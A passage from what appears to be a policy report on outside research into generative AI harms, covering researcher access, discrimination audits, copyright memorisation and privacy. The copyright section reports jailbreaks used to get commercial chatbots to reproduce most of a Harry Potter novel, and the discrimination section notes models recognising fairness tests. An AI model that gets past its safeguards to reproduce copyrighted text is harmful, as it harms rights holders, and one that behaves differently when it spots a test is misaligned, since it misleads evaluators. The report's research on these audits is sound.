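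A better agreement would be easy to write. Researchers would register their plan, and the developer would keep the log of changes. A university or statistics office would hold the data on secure computers. A common fund, like the one for panels, would pay for the research. The developer would have 30 days to object on privacy or security grounds, and an outside referee would settle disputes. After that, the researchers could publish.

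### Research without permission

Some researchers run experiments without the company's cooperation, as a team did in 2024 when it used software to alter the feeds of 1,256 American users of X as they scrolled. The team filtered out posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes and partisan hostility, and found that the ranking of posts directly affected political hostility, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. This doesn't refute the Meta papers, since the platform, the year and the change to the feed were all different. But the experiment tested the sort of new design that Meta had not let its academics try.

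Outsiders who probe a chatbot this way may be breaking its terms of service. Writing on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website in 2024, Shayne Longpre, who later worked on the FLARE-AI reporting form, and several other researchers proposed a safe harbour. Developers would leave researchers' accounts open and promise not to sue the researchers under, for example, American laws against hacking and bypassing copyright protection. In return, they would obey the law, protect users' privacy and report flaws responsibly.

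Outsiders who test a company's model face a legal risk. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. A novelist with less legal support might decide not to test whether a chatbot can reproduce her book.

Developers object that criminals could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on what someone did, which a court or an independent reviewer can judge afterwards. This standard is reasonable for most social harms, since a person who requests 2,000 job references is unlikely to be planning a crime. It is harder to apply to sexual images, because the test itself may cause harm.

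OpenAI extended its own safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. But researchers who receive free credits through its programme must still follow its ordinary usage policies, and the company may warn people doing safety research or cut off their access.

A safe harbour protects only the research that outsiders can already do as ordinary users. It doesn't give them usage records or training data, and neither do free subscriptions. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) notes that researchers who study AI itself had asked for model weights and training data, which the offer does not include.

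### A legal right to data

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring very large online platforms and search engines to give data to researchers if a national regulator has vetted them and they are studying "systemic risks" such as the spread of harmful misinformation. The data can include users' posts, information about accounts, and how the company selects content and tests its algorithms. Researchers must protect users' privacy, but they do not need the company to approve their research question.

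Until recently this did not clearly cover chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, making it the first chatbot designated under the act. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 159 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), so researchers could not yet rely on the new right in December 2026. A standalone chatbot with fewer than 45 million European users remains outside these rules.

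It is also uncertain what data researchers will be able to get. A request for figures on how often ChatGPT answers questions about voting, and with which sources, seems to fit the law well. A request for a list of the novels in its training data seems much less certain to succeed, because lawmakers wrote the act for services that show users content from other people. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many such questions to remain open until the Commission's supervision begins.

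Experience with social media suggests that researchers will have to wait for data. Heiss and Freiling report that many platforms have read the rules narrowly and have rejected or delayed applications without a clear reason. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide revenue, which should help if it is willing to fine companies for refusing data requests.

### Why these four harms?

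Joint research could cover more than discrimination, copyright, privacy and misinformation. Reuel and colleagues used a list of seven social effects that includes energy use and the working conditions of content moderators but omits copyright and misinformation. Researchers who choose a short list need a reason for what they leave out.

Four criteria seem sensible for choosing which harms to study jointly: how many people a harm affects, how badly it affects them, how much of the evidence only developers hold, and how much developers neglect it. The third matters most because outsiders could study a harm alone if they had the evidence. The ratings below are rough judgments.

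| Harm | Scale | Severity | Evidence only developers hold | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Large | Moderate to high | Some: causes, and use by businesses | Moderate |
| Copyright | Moderate | Moderate, mostly financial | Most: training data | High |
| Privacy | Moderate | High for some victims | Most: training data | High |
| Misinformation | Large | Varies widely | Some: what people ask and how often | Moderate |
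| Mental health | Large | Very high for a few | Most: private conversations over months | Moderate |
| Sexual imagery | Large | Very high | Some: users' requests and blocked attempts | Varies by developer |
| Jobs | Potentially very large | High | Little: employers and statistics offices have more | Low |

Copyright and privacy are good subjects for joint research because the crucial evidence is in the training data. The case for privacy is stronger. Reuel and colleagues found that none of the reports published with the 22 models they counted for the second quarter of 2025 mentioned a privacy evaluation, although the next quarter's reports were somewhat better. They attribute the gap partly to a lack of reliable methods. A joint project to build better tests might fix that, whereas a law requiring more reporting would not.

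Mental health is the strongest other candidate and probably deserves a fifth place. A person may become dependent on a chatbot over months of private conversation, which no outsider can observe. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers ran automated checks on more than 3 million conversations without reading them, surveyed over 4,000 users, and drew on a 28-day randomised trial with 981 people. A university could have run the trial by itself, but it could not have checked the conversations or surveyed those users without the developer.

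Sexual imagery is at least as harmful as anything on the original list, as Grok's 3 million images showed. But preventing it mainly requires testing before release and a developer willing to act, not years of research, because it is already clear that an image editor should not undress children. AI's effect on jobs is worth researching, but it is a weaker case for joint research with developers. A developer's records can show that people use a chatbot to write contracts, but not whether a law firm then hired fewer trainees. OpenAI is also already paying economists to study the effect on jobs.

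Whether joint research should keep covering discrimination is a closer call, because outsiders can find much of it alone. The reason to keep it is that developers have been losing interest. Reuel and colleagues found that reporting on bias had declined over time, and one person at a company told them that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same person said that companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business figures or satisfy a regulator. If developers choose the research questions, joint research will tend to miss the harms they already neglect, which is a good reason to let the body that runs the common fund choose the questions instead.

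## Discrimination

Outsiders can study much of the discrimination in these tools without a developer's help, but they first have to decide which kind to look for. A tool treats people unequally if it responds differently to requests that are identical except for a sign of who someone is, such as a name. Its quality of service is unequal if it works less well for some groups, for instance by making more mistakes in Somali than in English. It can also produce demeaning or stereotyped content, such as pictures in which every cleaner is a dark-skinned woman.

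Suppose a city gives tenants a chatbot for housing advice. Testers ask how to appeal against an eviction, signing some messages Emily and others Amina, and get equally good advice under both names. When they ask again in Somali, the chatbot leaves out the deadline for appealing. They also ask for ten short stories about a burglary, and in nine of them the burglar is Somali. A developer that had run only the test with names could truthfully report that it found no bias, even though a tenant who asked in Somali could miss the deadline and lose her home.

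### Testing with matched CVs

The usual test for unequal treatment comes from economists, who have long sent employers fictitious applications under different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted it for 14 language models:

1. They collected about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States.
2. For each job they created four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender.
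3. They gave one candidate a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name, using lists from earlier experiments with employers.
4. They showed the model one candidate at a time and asked whether to invite that person to a telephone interview, yes or no.
5. They counted the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers.

The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding name in 443. The formula for the matched job references works here too:

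gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.12 percentage points

standard error = √(1,396 − 510²/24,024) / 24,024 ≈ 0.155 points

95% interval ≈ 2.12 ± 1.96 × 0.155, or 1.82 to 2.43 points

Gao and colleagues got the same interval with a method that accounts for the four pairs sharing one advertisement. The gap is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. It is also larger than the 1.6-point gap that an earlier experiment found among human recruiters and hiring systems at 108 large American companies.

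Whether 2.12 points is a large gap depends on what share of applicants the model accepts. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by American regulators, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If a model accepts 50% of one group and 52.12% of the other, the ratio is 0.96, well above that threshold. If it accepts 5% and 7.12%, the gap is the same but the ratio is 0.70, which is below the threshold. A panel should publish both selection rates so that readers can calculate the gap and the ratio.

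### What tests of newer models have found

Of the other 13 models, all released in 2024 or later, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by as much as 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training explains these results. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and with only one model from 2023 it is hard to say what was typical then.

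Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less evidence of discrimination. They sent five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients. The models rated people, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four people at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Ratings for Black-sounding names were about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, a tiny gap in the same direction as those Gao and colleagues found.

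The null result has limits. Vohra and Ravikiran tested their method by planting artificial disparities in the patient rankings. The method reliably detected the large ones but not the smallest. For loans and patients, they could not rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one an earlier study had reported.

Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by about a tenth of a place. This is roughly twice the largest effect of race or gender, but the two estimates are too uncertain to say that order matters more. An employer who listed candidates alphabetically might give Adams a small advantage over Zhang, and a test that changed only the names would not reveal it.

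When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models four identical applications under different names, the models ranked all four equally every time and later described the request as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. When the applications also differed in quality, which made the comparison less obvious, the models described it that way in only 2% of cases. A panel that puts identical applications side by side will therefore learn almost nothing about how a model ranks real applicants.

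Other studies had differing results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study with 750,000 requests in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured White female-sounding names, and another in which Black women got the least favourable advice. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a test of 30,384 evaluations that found almost no effect of race or gender, apart from small effects in some models and contexts.

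Part of the disagreement comes from how testers signal someone's group, for example by name or dialect. Tonneau and colleagues sent models 14.8 million requests and found that the size and even the direction of the bias could change with the signal. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that their results may not apply to dialect, and they cite earlier research in which models responded more favorably to a group that the request named than to one it only implied. A tenant who writes in a dialect may therefore get worse treatment than tests with names would predict.

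Older benchmarks are even further from real use. In BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions from 2021, a model is given short scenes involving two people and has to answer questions such as which of them committed a crime. Often the scene doesn't include enough information to tell, and the correct answer is "cannot be determined". A model can learn to give that answer whenever a question looks like this, especially if the questions were in its training data, but it has to choose between people when a recruiter asks it for a shortlist of five.

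### The audit of LinkedIn

LinkedIn Talent Search, which ranks the site's members for recruiters, is not a generative AI tool, but a recent audit of it shows that outsiders can test a system at scale with little money and no permission. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) used a version of the recruiting service that costs $170 a month after a free trial. They ran 78 searches and collected the rankings of about 26,000 candidates.

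They had a specific claim to check. LinkedIn had said in 2019 that it adjusted its rankings so that the proportions of men and women near the top roughly matched those among all the candidates a search returned. It measured the result with a figure called skew:

skew = ln(group's share of the top places / group's share of all matching candidates)

If women are 40% of the matching candidates but 30% of the first 25, their skew is ln(0.30/0.40), or about −0.29. A skew of zero would mean a proportionate share. LinkedIn reported an average skew of −0.011 for the worse-off group in the first 100 places, which is almost proportionate.

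Behzad and colleagues estimated candidates' gender from their first names, and these estimates matched people's judgments 95% of the time. In the 12 searches with the most complete data, the skew was significantly worse than LinkedIn's figure throughout the first 100 candidates. Women were most under-represented among the first 25 candidates, and the difference had nearly disappeared by the third or fourth page. However, recruiters start at the top and may never get that far. Women also dropped out of the top 50 more often than men when the researchers repeated a search on later days.

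The audit has weaknesses that a panel with proper access could avoid. The cheap version shows only people within three steps of the recruiter's own connections. The software that estimated race agreed with people just 72% of the time, even with only two categories, so the findings on race are much less reliable. The researchers tried to create fictitious candidates for a controlled test, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks stopped them. Without matched candidates, they could not tell whether the men at the top were better qualified.

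They want LinkedIn to give auditors direct access to the search system, documentation of its ranking methods, better demographic statistics and test profiles that real recruiters never see. The test profiles would probably help most because they would allow paired tests on the real service. Demographic data is harder to supply. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) reports that LinkedIn knows the race of only about 6% of its American members, who volunteered the information and may not be typical.

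### New York City's compulsory audits

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have needed a yearly bias audit to use certain automated tools that select or score job applicants. An independent auditor compares selection rates by sex and race, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish results that show large disparities and continue to use the tool.

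Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for these summaries and found 116 audits, covering only about 2% of the Fortune 500. In 53% of the audits, at least one group's selection rate was less than four-fifths of the comparison group's. The law therefore succeeded in making some unflattering results public.

However, the figures are often hard to interpret. Most audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and sometimes these applicants far outnumbered those counted. Some auditors had too few real applicants and used invented data instead, including scores from a random number generator. Random scores will look fair to every group, so an audit based on them can't be used to judge the tool the employer actually uses.

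The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers. For example, the insurer Swiss Re posts on its website an audit that Idiro Analytics (2026) did for the software company Phenom, using data on about 12.5 million applications. Asian applicants had the highest selection rate, 53.3%, and White applicants the lowest, 46.2%, a ratio of 0.87. This passes the four-fifths rule, but the pooled totals do not show how applicants to any one company fared.

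Critics think the law covers too little. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits measure only one type of bias, and only for race and gender, and that employers have wide discretion over whether the law applies to them. The audits leave out age and disability, although older workers are among those suing Workday, a major supplier of screening software. A federal judge allowed that case to proceed in June 2026. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules do not specify whether an auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. The law probably wouldn't cover the writing assistant with the biased references either, because it neither selects nor scores anyone. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* concludes that the law's scope appears too narrow to meaningfully change employers'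 behaviour.

Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025 and criticised how the city handled complaints and checked compliance. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the responsible agency has since become more aggressive in general under a new commissioner. More inspections might produce more audits, but those audits would still omit age and disability.

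### What only real use can show

A panel can run matched-pair tests before release, but some discrimination appears only when people apply for real jobs. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4.2 million applications that the company pymetrics had screened with online games between 2018 and 2022. The screening tools were not generative AI and did not judge names or CVs, so a test that changed only the name would have found nothing.

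Overall, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, they found that in 10.6% of those with enough data, Black applicants' selection rate was below four-fifths of the highest group's, by more than chance would explain. More than a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to these positions. Pooled audits can evidently miss disparities in many individual positions, which is a strong argument against them.

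Outside researchers had unusually good terms of access because pymetrics could not edit, restrict or veto their research. The access let them follow the same person across employers. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected every time, which is more than chance would predict and which no single employer could have seen in its own records.

The people using a tool also affect its results. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) concludes that the combination of recruiter and AI is "more than the sum of its parts", so testing the tool alone may not reveal whom recruiters will contact. Even an organisation that uses a tool may lack the information to check it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found that the agency did not have key details of how its supplier's software matched candidates to jobs.

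| Question | What a panel can do before release | Who has the missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Does a name change the answer? | Run disguised matched pairs, with ratings as well as rankings | Developers and customers know which instructions people really use |
| Does the tool work equally well in every language and dialect? | Have fluent specialists grade the same tasks in each | Community groups know how their members write; developers know which languages users choose |
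| Does it demean anyone? | Produce hundreds of stories and pictures, and have people from different backgrounds grade them | Users and complaints bodies see what the panel did not think to request |
| Who gets the job? | Very little | Employers have the outcomes, software suppliers have scores across employers, and courts can order both to disclose them |

### What counts as fair

People who agree on the figures may still disagree about whether a tool is fair. Gao and colleagues consider a gap in either direction unfair, so a model fails if it favours Black-sounding or White-sounding names. Others might accept a small tilt towards groups that human employers often reject. An employer who used such a model could still treat two equally qualified people differently because of race, which American law generally forbids.

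In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. His order criticised developers for building diversity goals into their models, citing one that had changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. The newer models' preference for Black-sounding and female names gives this concern some support, if developers' training caused it.

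Critics reply that an uncorrected model is not neutral either, because it learns from text written by people with prejudices. GPT-3.5-turbo's bias toward White-sounding names lends some support to this argument. Without some correction, a developer might pass on the biased hiring habits of past employers. A paired test is useful to both sides because it can detect old prejudice and excessive correction equally well.

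Testing a tool with identical CVs cannot settle what to do when real applicants differ. Suppose a screening tool marks down anyone with a two-year career break. It scores identical CVs the same, but it rejects more women because more women take time off to care for children. Some people consider the tool fair because it applies the same rule to everyone. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against this kind of unequal effect. Others think the employer should have to show that the rule is necessary for the job. A panel can measure how many more women the tool rejects, but finding out whether people who took a break do the job any worse requires employers' records.

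## Copyright

A novelist could complain that a developer copied her novel to train a chatbot without paying her, and that the chatbot reproduces pages of it for anyone who asks. A panel can test whether the chatbot reproduces the novel, but testing its answers can't settle whether the training was lawful, because that depends on where the developer got the book, what it did with the copy and how courts interpret the law. A chatbot trained on a pirated novel might never repeat a sentence of it, and a chatbot might recite a poem that its developer had paid to use.

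### How researchers measure memorisation

Extraction means getting a model to output text it has memorised. A model can also hold memorised text that nobody has yet extracted.

The most thorough study of books is by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They give a model a short passage from a book and calculate the probability that it continues with exactly the author's next words. To do this, they multiply together the probabilities that the model gives to each correct word. If it gives every word in a 50-word passage a probability of 90%, the probability of the whole passage is:

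0.9^50 ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5%

If a model gives each successive word of a 50-word passage a probability of 99%, it has about a 61% chance of reproducing the whole passage. At 50% per word, the chance is less than one in a quadrillion. A model is therefore likely to reproduce a long passage only if it is almost certain of nearly every word, which rarely happens unless it has memorised the passage.

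Researchers measure text in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. Cooper and colleagues gave each model 50 tokens (about 37 words) from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. They then moved ten characters further into the book and repeated the calculation. *The Great Gatsby* alone required about 27,000 calculations. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%, or about once in 1,000 attempts.

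They also tested the method on books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold, which is good evidence that the method does not misclassify lucky guesses as memorization.

### What the open models had memorised

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with published weights on 200 books from Books3, an unauthorised online collection of nearly 200,000. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. The table compares Harry Potter with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

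| Model | Book | Share of the book in passages with a probability of at least 1% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The researchers then got Llama 3.1 70B to generate a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter novel from only the first few words of its first chapter.

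An average can hide how much of a particular book a model has memorised. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but it contained nearly all of *1984*. A developer could truthfully publish the average without Orwell's publisher learning this.

Larger models generally memorise more, and so do models trained many times on the same text. Famous books are more likely to be memorised because other websites quote them. But models of similar size also differ. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for a DeepSeek model with 67 billion parameters. Cooper and colleagues attribute such differences to training choices, like whether the developer removes duplicates.

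The result also depends on how much text the tester supplies. The share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* that Llama 3.1 70B was found to have memorised rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the researchers supplied 800 tokens at a time instead of 50. Reports that omit this detail are hard to compare with others.

### Extracting books from commercial models

Commercial models have safeguards against reciting books, and outsiders usually cannot see all of the models' word probabilities. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, using 13 books. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. For two models, they first needed a jailbreak, a request designed to get round the safeguards. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words.

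| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter novel recovered | Cost of the continuation requests | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

Harry Potter was an extreme case, and most attempts to extract books still in copyright recovered 10% or less of the text. The table can't reliably show which developer was most careful, because the researchers used different settings for each model. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which shows that a safeguard worked, but the model may have memorised more.

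Ahmed and colleagues told the developers what they had found and waited 90 days before publishing. At the end of that time, the method still worked on some of the systems. Developers have since released newer models, whose results may be better or worse.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained three commercial models further on novels, then gave them plot summaries of other books. They reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of those books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this figure is unreliable because it counts matches of only five words, and a phrase like "two cups on the table" could easily match by coincidence. The summaries also supplied names and events that a model could rearrange into the author's wording.

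Cooper worked on both extraction studies, so this is partly a defence of a rival method, but the objection is convincing. In Liu and colleagues' own breakdown, at least three-quarters of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words. They did not test the procedure on books the models could never have seen. Cooper accepts that the longest runs, of up to about 460 words, are genuine. The study therefore shows that further training can bring out memorised text, but not how much of each book the models had memorised.

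### Pictures that copy a character

Counting matching words does not work for pictures, so *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) measured how closely the output of two image models resembled human paintings. It first measured how similar each human work was to its nearest match in the same style, then flagged a generated image if its similarity to a painting exceeded 99% of those scores. About 25 images per model would have been flagged by chance. The audit flagged none from Stable Diffusion and seven from Latent Diffusion, and all seven showed entirely different subjects from the paintings they had been matched with.

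This is reassuring about copies of whole paintings, but a picture can infringe copyright without matching any training image. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) gives the example of Super Mario, whom image models can draw in new poses and scenes even when the request is generic. A search for near-duplicates would miss such pictures, so a panel would need people to look at the output and a copyright lawyer to judge the difficult cases.

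### What American courts have decided

Developers argue that training on copyrighted works is fair use, an American exception that allows some copying without permission, because training transforms the works into something new. OpenAI and Google also told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that their models contain no copies of the training data. Rights holders reply that developers take their work to produce competing material. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, adds in an October 2026 brief that developers could buy licences because a market for training data already exists.

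In the extraction studies, the results for Llama 3.1 70B contradict the claim that models hold no copies of the works they were trained on. The results for *Sandman Slim* show that a model also doesn't store a compressed copy of every work in its training data.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that training could be fair use. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that each decision depended on the evidence in that case. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge treated training separately from Anthropic's storage of pirated books. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) puts the number of those books at more than seven million. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement was approved in July 2026. Because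 a settlement does not decide the law, whether other developers may train on books without permission remains open.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge said that AI-generated works could harm the market for human ones enough to count against fair use, but that the plaintiffs had not shown such harm. Neither group of plaintiffs had shown that the models would reproduce substantial parts of their books. Better tests might not have helped Kadrey, because the models had memorised so little of his novel *Sandman Slim*.

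The first ruling on AI training by a US appeals court came on 29 September 2026. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court rejected the fair-use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to train a competing search engine. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, so Madigan (2026), of the Copyright Alliance, may be too confident in arguing that the reasoning should worry developers of generative AI.

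Williams (2026) notes in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that by 5 November American courts had still not settled how copyright law applies to AI training. The lawsuits against OpenAI in New York had reached the stage at which a judge can decide issues without a trial.

### Munich, London and Luxembourg

European courts have disagreed about whether a model can be an illegal copy. In 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German organisation that collects royalties for songwriters, in a case against OpenAI about nine songs. OpenAI's models reproduced the lyrics in response to simple requests, such as one for a chorus. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that this convinced the court that the models contained the lyrics, and that both the models and their answers infringed copyright. OpenAI had argued that users were responsible for what they asked for, according to the law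 firm MME (2026), but the court disagreed. By January 2026 the judgment was under appeal.

The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about models in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion. The court held that AI models are not infringing copies, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. Stability lost on a trademark claim about its images, though. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the copyright question to the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

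Getty is also willing to do business with AI companies. In June it agreed to license pictures to OpenAI (Gould, 2026, *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*). The agreement is for displaying pictures, so it is weaker evidence of a market for training data than the Copyright Alliance might want.

The European Union's highest court is considering a complaint by a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, that Google's Gemini chatbot reused its news articles. In a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026, the court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, recommended that the court decline to answer the questions about training, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the articles. But he thought a chatbot could infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances by retrieving articles from the web and reusing them in its answers, according to the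 Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

A chatbot with web search can reproduce an article published that morning. Testing the model without search would miss this copying, because the model cannot have memorised the article.

### The European code and the summary of training data

Developers that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's Code of Practice promise to:

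- adopt a copyright policy and make someone responsible for it
- collect only lawfully accessible material when they crawl the web, without getting round paywalls, and avoid known piracy sites
- obey machine-readable requests not to use a website's content for training
- take proportionate steps to prevent infringing output, and forbid infringing uses in their terms
- give rights holders a contact for complaints

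These promises cover both how developers collect works and what their models produce. But the chapter sets no standard test or maximum rate for reproduction. One developer could test whether its model reproduces text from 200 novels, another could install a filter without measuring how well it works, and both could say that their steps were proportionate.

The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content whether or not they sign the code. The European Commission's template asks them to name large public datasets, describe other sources and list the web domains from which they took the most content, which for most developers means the top 10%. This list may include a newspaper's website but is unlikely to show whether a particular novel was used. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market in August 2025.

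### What a panel could find before release

A panel could begin with 200 books, including bestsellers, obscure novels and works volunteered by their authors. It would add some books published after the model was trained, which should produce no matches. The panel would count only near-exact matches of at least 37 words and report the worst results as well as the average, because an average could hide one fully memorised novel.

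Reporting ordinary requests and attacks separately is especially important for copyright. Cooper and colleagues think the case for holding a developer liable is stronger when simple requests produce infringing text, and weaker when someone has to try hundreds or thousands of times to get it. The Munich judgment also relied on simple requests. To test a chatbot with web search, the panel would ask about recent news and compare the answers with the articles. To test an image tool, it would request characters both by name and by description.

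Extraction does less harm when it is expensive. Few people would spend $120 to get a slightly faulty Harry Potter novel out of a chatbot when they could buy the book for much less. A free answer that repeats most of a news article is a more realistic substitute for the original.

Someone has to inspect the training data and the records of how the developer obtained it to learn whether the developer bought its books, downloaded pirated copies or ignored a publisher's request not to collect its work. Inspection can also improve the tests. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) searched a music model's entire training set for matches to the instrumental parts it generated, then had listeners judge the closest ones. The study found one copied recording whose owners the system had not already credited. Without the training set, the researchers would have had to guess which recordings to compare.

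### Why developers resist joint research

A developer that lets a university search its training data may give copyright holders evidence to sue it. If researchers find that a model has memorised a novel, for example, the novelist's lawyers could use that finding. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work, so damages for 10,000 books could reach $1.5 billion. Cooper and colleagues note that courts might also order a developer to destroy a model that counts as an infringing copy.

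Litigation also affects researchers who work alone. Cooper reports that people suing AI companies, or considering it, had asked about *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* because they wanted to cite it. A growing share of research in the field comes from people with a stake in the lawsuits. Cooper no longer starts new work on the subject, partly because correcting other people's errors took so much time.

Joint research could start with books that are out of copyright. A developer and a university could train small models on one, ten or 100 copies of *Frankenstein*, then measure how much each model memorised and which safeguards stopped it from reproducing the text. Nobody could sue over the results, and other developers could use them to reduce memorisation. This would be fairer than reassuring developers by keeping the results of joint research out of court, because authors might then learn that a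 developer had used their books and be unable to do anything about it.

A novelist would not learn from this research whether her book was in the training data. Developers facing lawsuits are unlikely to volunteer that information, so she will probably need a court order or a stricter disclosure law to get it.

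## Privacy

People usually can't find out whether their home address is in the training data, just as novelists usually can't find out whether their books are. But a chatbot must reproduce a lot of a novel to do its author much harm, while a single line containing an address can lead a stalker to someone's home. Tools can also harm people's privacy without repeating anything from their training data.

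| Harm | Example | What a panel can test before release |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating personal data from training | A chatbot completes "Amina lives at" with her real address | A good deal, if it can check answers against the training data |
| Inventing false statements about real people | It tells an employer that a nurse lost her licence, which never happened | How often this happens for a sample of people, but not who else it will happen to |
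| Inferring private facts from harmless text | It works out a man's town and age from posts about a tram strike and a school reunion | Most of it, with volunteers who know the right answers |
| Leaking what users typed or what a connected account holds | An assistant that reads email sends a payslip to a stranger | Known attacks, using invented accounts; the developer's own servers need a security audit |

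### Repeating personal data

Training text from the web contains millions of instances of personal information, according to *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026), and many collections have no documentation of it. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) found many birthdays, email addresses and home addresses in one widely used collection, even though its makers had filtered it.

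Language models can reproduce personal details from their training data. In an early study, researchers had GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, generate a lot of text, then picked out passages it had probably memorised, partly by comparing its word probabilities with those of other models. They recovered hundreds of exact training passages, according to *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026). The extractable material included people's names and addresses, according to *The Model's Language Matters* (2025).

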